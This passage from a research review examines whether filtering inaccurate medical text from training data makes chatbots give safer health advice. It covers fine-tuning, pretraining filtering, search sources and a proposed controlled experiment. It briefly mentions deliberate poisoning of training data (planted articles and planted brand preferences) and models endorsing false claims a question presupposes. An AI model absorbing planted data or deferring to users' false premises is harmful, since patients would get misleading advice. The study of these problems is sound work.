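The data had a large effect on safety, but the HealthBench scores barely reflected it. Llama's share of safe replies nearly doubled, while its HealthBench score changed by no more than 1.5 points. A developer choosing between the mixtures by HealthBench score would have seen little reason to prefer the safer ones.

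However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing bad answers. The rewritten answers came from a much stronger model, so the small models could have learned its caution and style as well as better medical information. The rewriting instructions used the same five risk categories as the safety test, which gave the safety set an advantage. A language model judged the replies, though clinicians agreed with it on 88.8% of a sample (kappa 0.73).

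Another of their experiments is more like filtering, because it removed examples without adding any. It started with 25,000 answers, of which 20,000 were rewritten and 5,000 were originals that GPT-5.6 Sol had rated high-risk. The selection method learns a weight for each example, using the clinician-reviewed answers as a guide, and drops the 20% with the lowest weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.1: safe replies | Qwen3: safe replies |
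|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 answers | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| 20,000 chosen at random | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| 20,000 chosen for safety | 69.3% | 85.6% |

Random selection accounts for almost half of Llama's 12-point improvement, even though it leaves the mix of safe and risky answers about the same. Shorter training or luck could explain that part. The gap between the last two rows better estimates the effect of choosing safer examples, and it is 6.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test of 466 questions, on which chance alone could produce gaps of roughly 6 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. The results suggest that choosing safer examples helps, but they don't establish by how much.

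### Filtering before pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained matched models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, with and without medical text. They filtered FineWeb-Edu either by dropping whole medical documents or by excluding individual medical tokens from training. But they removed medical text whether it was true or false, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that a developer might not want a model to have.

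The largest filtered models scored close to chance on MedMCQA and MedQA, but their scores on non-medical subjects changed little. Rathi and Radford also tested the models on common health questions from HealthSearchQA, which supplied 91 of the questions Draelos and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the replies after token filtering about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One reply described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

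This is good evidence that changes to pretraining text can change a model's health advice, but here the change was for the worse. A filter that removed only false claims would be a very different intervention. A filter that removed too much accurate text about a rare disease might also worsen the model's answers about that disease.

Filtering training data has worked as intended in other fields. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford report that the model was ten times better than models with the best post-training safeguards at resisting later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. They also cite *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which Maini and colleagues altered pretraining data to encourage better behaviour.

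A filter for medical errors has to distinguish accurate from inaccurate documents on the same subject, whereas a filter for weapons research can select documents by subject. Removing the inaccurate documents might also have drawbacks. Rathi and Radford cite experiments by Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it and harder to train to refuse toxic requests.

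Rathi and Radford's own models seem at first to contradict this, because after token removal a model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to detect words it had never been trained on, whereas toxic text consists of familiar words in an unfamiliar context. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which had been removed from the training data, and this supports their explanation.

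Medical misinformation is more like toxic text in this respect. A corpus stripped of claims that cinnamon cures diabetes would still contain text about cinnamon, diabetes and metformin, so a patient's question about the cure would have no unfamiliar words to cue the model. The model might reject the claim because its training data explained how diabetes works, or accept it because the data contained no rebuttal. Nobody appears to have tested which is more likely. Until someone does, corpus builders have good reason to keep documents that debunk myths.

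### What else affects an answer?

A model's safety also depends on later training. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the rate of health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months, during which the company released a new model to free users. By then, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The figures come from the company's own monitoring and don't separate the effect of the physicians' feedback from that of other changes to the model.

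The software around a model can also affect its medical advice. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional by itself and 59.0 in the version of ChatGPT for clinicians. If both used the same underlying model, pretraining data did not cause the 11-point difference.

Larger models usually do better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% on HealthBench, compared with 42.5% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. But specialised training can matter more than size. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, outperformed some much larger general models.

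The user's wording can change the advice even when the medical facts stay the same. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each case, adding details that specialists agreed should not alter the recommendations, and every model did worse on the variants. The effect can be larger when the wording contains a false claim. Jia and colleagues found that general-purpose models supported disputed claims about three times as often when the question assumed they were true.

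It is almost impossible to learn how training data affects safety by comparing finished chatbots. If one gives fewer unsafe answers than another, the cause could be a cleaner corpus, more feedback from physicians, a larger model or better instructions.

### Live search

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up bad information after training. SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a Simon Fraser University study in which researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The chatbots' answers to 540 queries contained 5,025 links, and 23.4% of them led to businesses that sell treatments. Jeremy Snyder, the lead author, says that many of the stem cell businesses make unsupported claims about treating Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy.

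| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Of the links to businesses, 17.3% led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism but not stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. Cleaning a pretraining corpus wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding such a page. The chatbots all had access to the same web, so the wide range in the table suggests developers can do a lot by controlling which sources a chatbot uses. However, the study counted links, and a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning against its treatment.

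Search can also make advice safer if the sources are good. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the four clinical search tools, which build their answers on medical articles and guidelines, had the lowest rates of severe error. On MedRedFlag, when Sambara and colleagues supplied medical references with each question, all five models gave the unsuitable advice less often but also corrected fewer false assumptions. MedGemma's correction rate fell from 71% to 36%.

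It isn't clear how much a search-based answer depends on the pages it cites. Agnoli and colleagues scored the pages behind Google's AI Overviews with the JAMA benchmarks and part of HONcode. These scores had almost no correlation with how well the overviews met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (−0.05 for JAMA and 0.10 for HONcode). This may only confirm that the two instruments don't measure accuracy. But overviews without citations did about as well as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may be answering mainly from what it learned in training and finding citations afterwards. If so, the quality of the training corpus would still matter for a chatbot that appears to rely on search.

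### The experiment that would settle the question

To measure the effect of cleaner data, researchers would have to train several copies of one model on corpora that differ only in their medical documents. An automated rater could filter the documents, as long as physicians audit a sample of each corpus to estimate its actual error rate. The table uses the earlier example of a million medical documents, of which 5% are inaccurate and a rater flags 13.5%.

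| Version | Medical documents | Inaccurate share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 5% |
| Filtered | Every flagged document replaced with one that the rater passed | 1.2% |
| Random | The same number replaced with documents chosen without regard to the rater | 5% |
| Worse | Sound documents replaced with flagged ones | 20% |

The replacements should cover the same subjects and have a similar length, so that the filtered model isn't trained on less medical text. The random version would show any effect of the replacement itself, which the fine-tuning results suggest could be considerable. The worse version is useful because reducing errors from 5% to 1.2% might have too small an effect to detect. If even a 20% error rate made little difference, builders could stop worrying about ordinary errors, though not about deliberate poisoning such as Alber and colleagues' planted articles.

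The models would have to be large enough to give usable advice. Rathi and Radford found that even their models with 1.8 billion parameters scored poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. Researchers should also train each version more than once, because two runs on the same data can give different results.

Every copy should then go through the same instruction tuning, with web search switched off. Testing the models before and after tuning would show whether it hides or removes the effect of the corpus, as it mostly did for the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

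The test should include patients' own questions, questions based on misconceptions, and requests for a plan of care. Some should cover topics where the corpora differ most in accuracy, and others topics where they hardly differ. If the model trained on filtered data improved equally on both, something other than the removal of errors would probably be responsible.

Two physicians who don't know which model wrote an answer should rate how badly it could harm the patient. They should record false advice and omissions separately, because filtering may reduce false advice without affecting omissions. Language models would be cheaper raters. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of them, but it cites a study in which different models' absolute scores barely agreed (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models could still pick out answers for physicians to examine more closely.

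The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of unsafe answers, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula is

answers per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If filtering halved the rate from 10% to 5%, about 430 answers from each model would be enough. If it reduced the rate only to 8%, the researchers would need about 3,200 from each. Having two physicians rate every one of those answers from all four models would take about 2,100 hours in total, at five minutes per rating. Giving every model the same questions should somewhat reduce the number of answers needed, because some questions are harder than others for all the models.

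If the model trained on filtered text still gave fewer unsafe answers than the one trained on randomly selected text after both were instruction-tuned, there would be a strong case for filtering medical text by accuracy. If the difference disappeared after tuning, developers would probably do better to spend the money on feedback from physicians.
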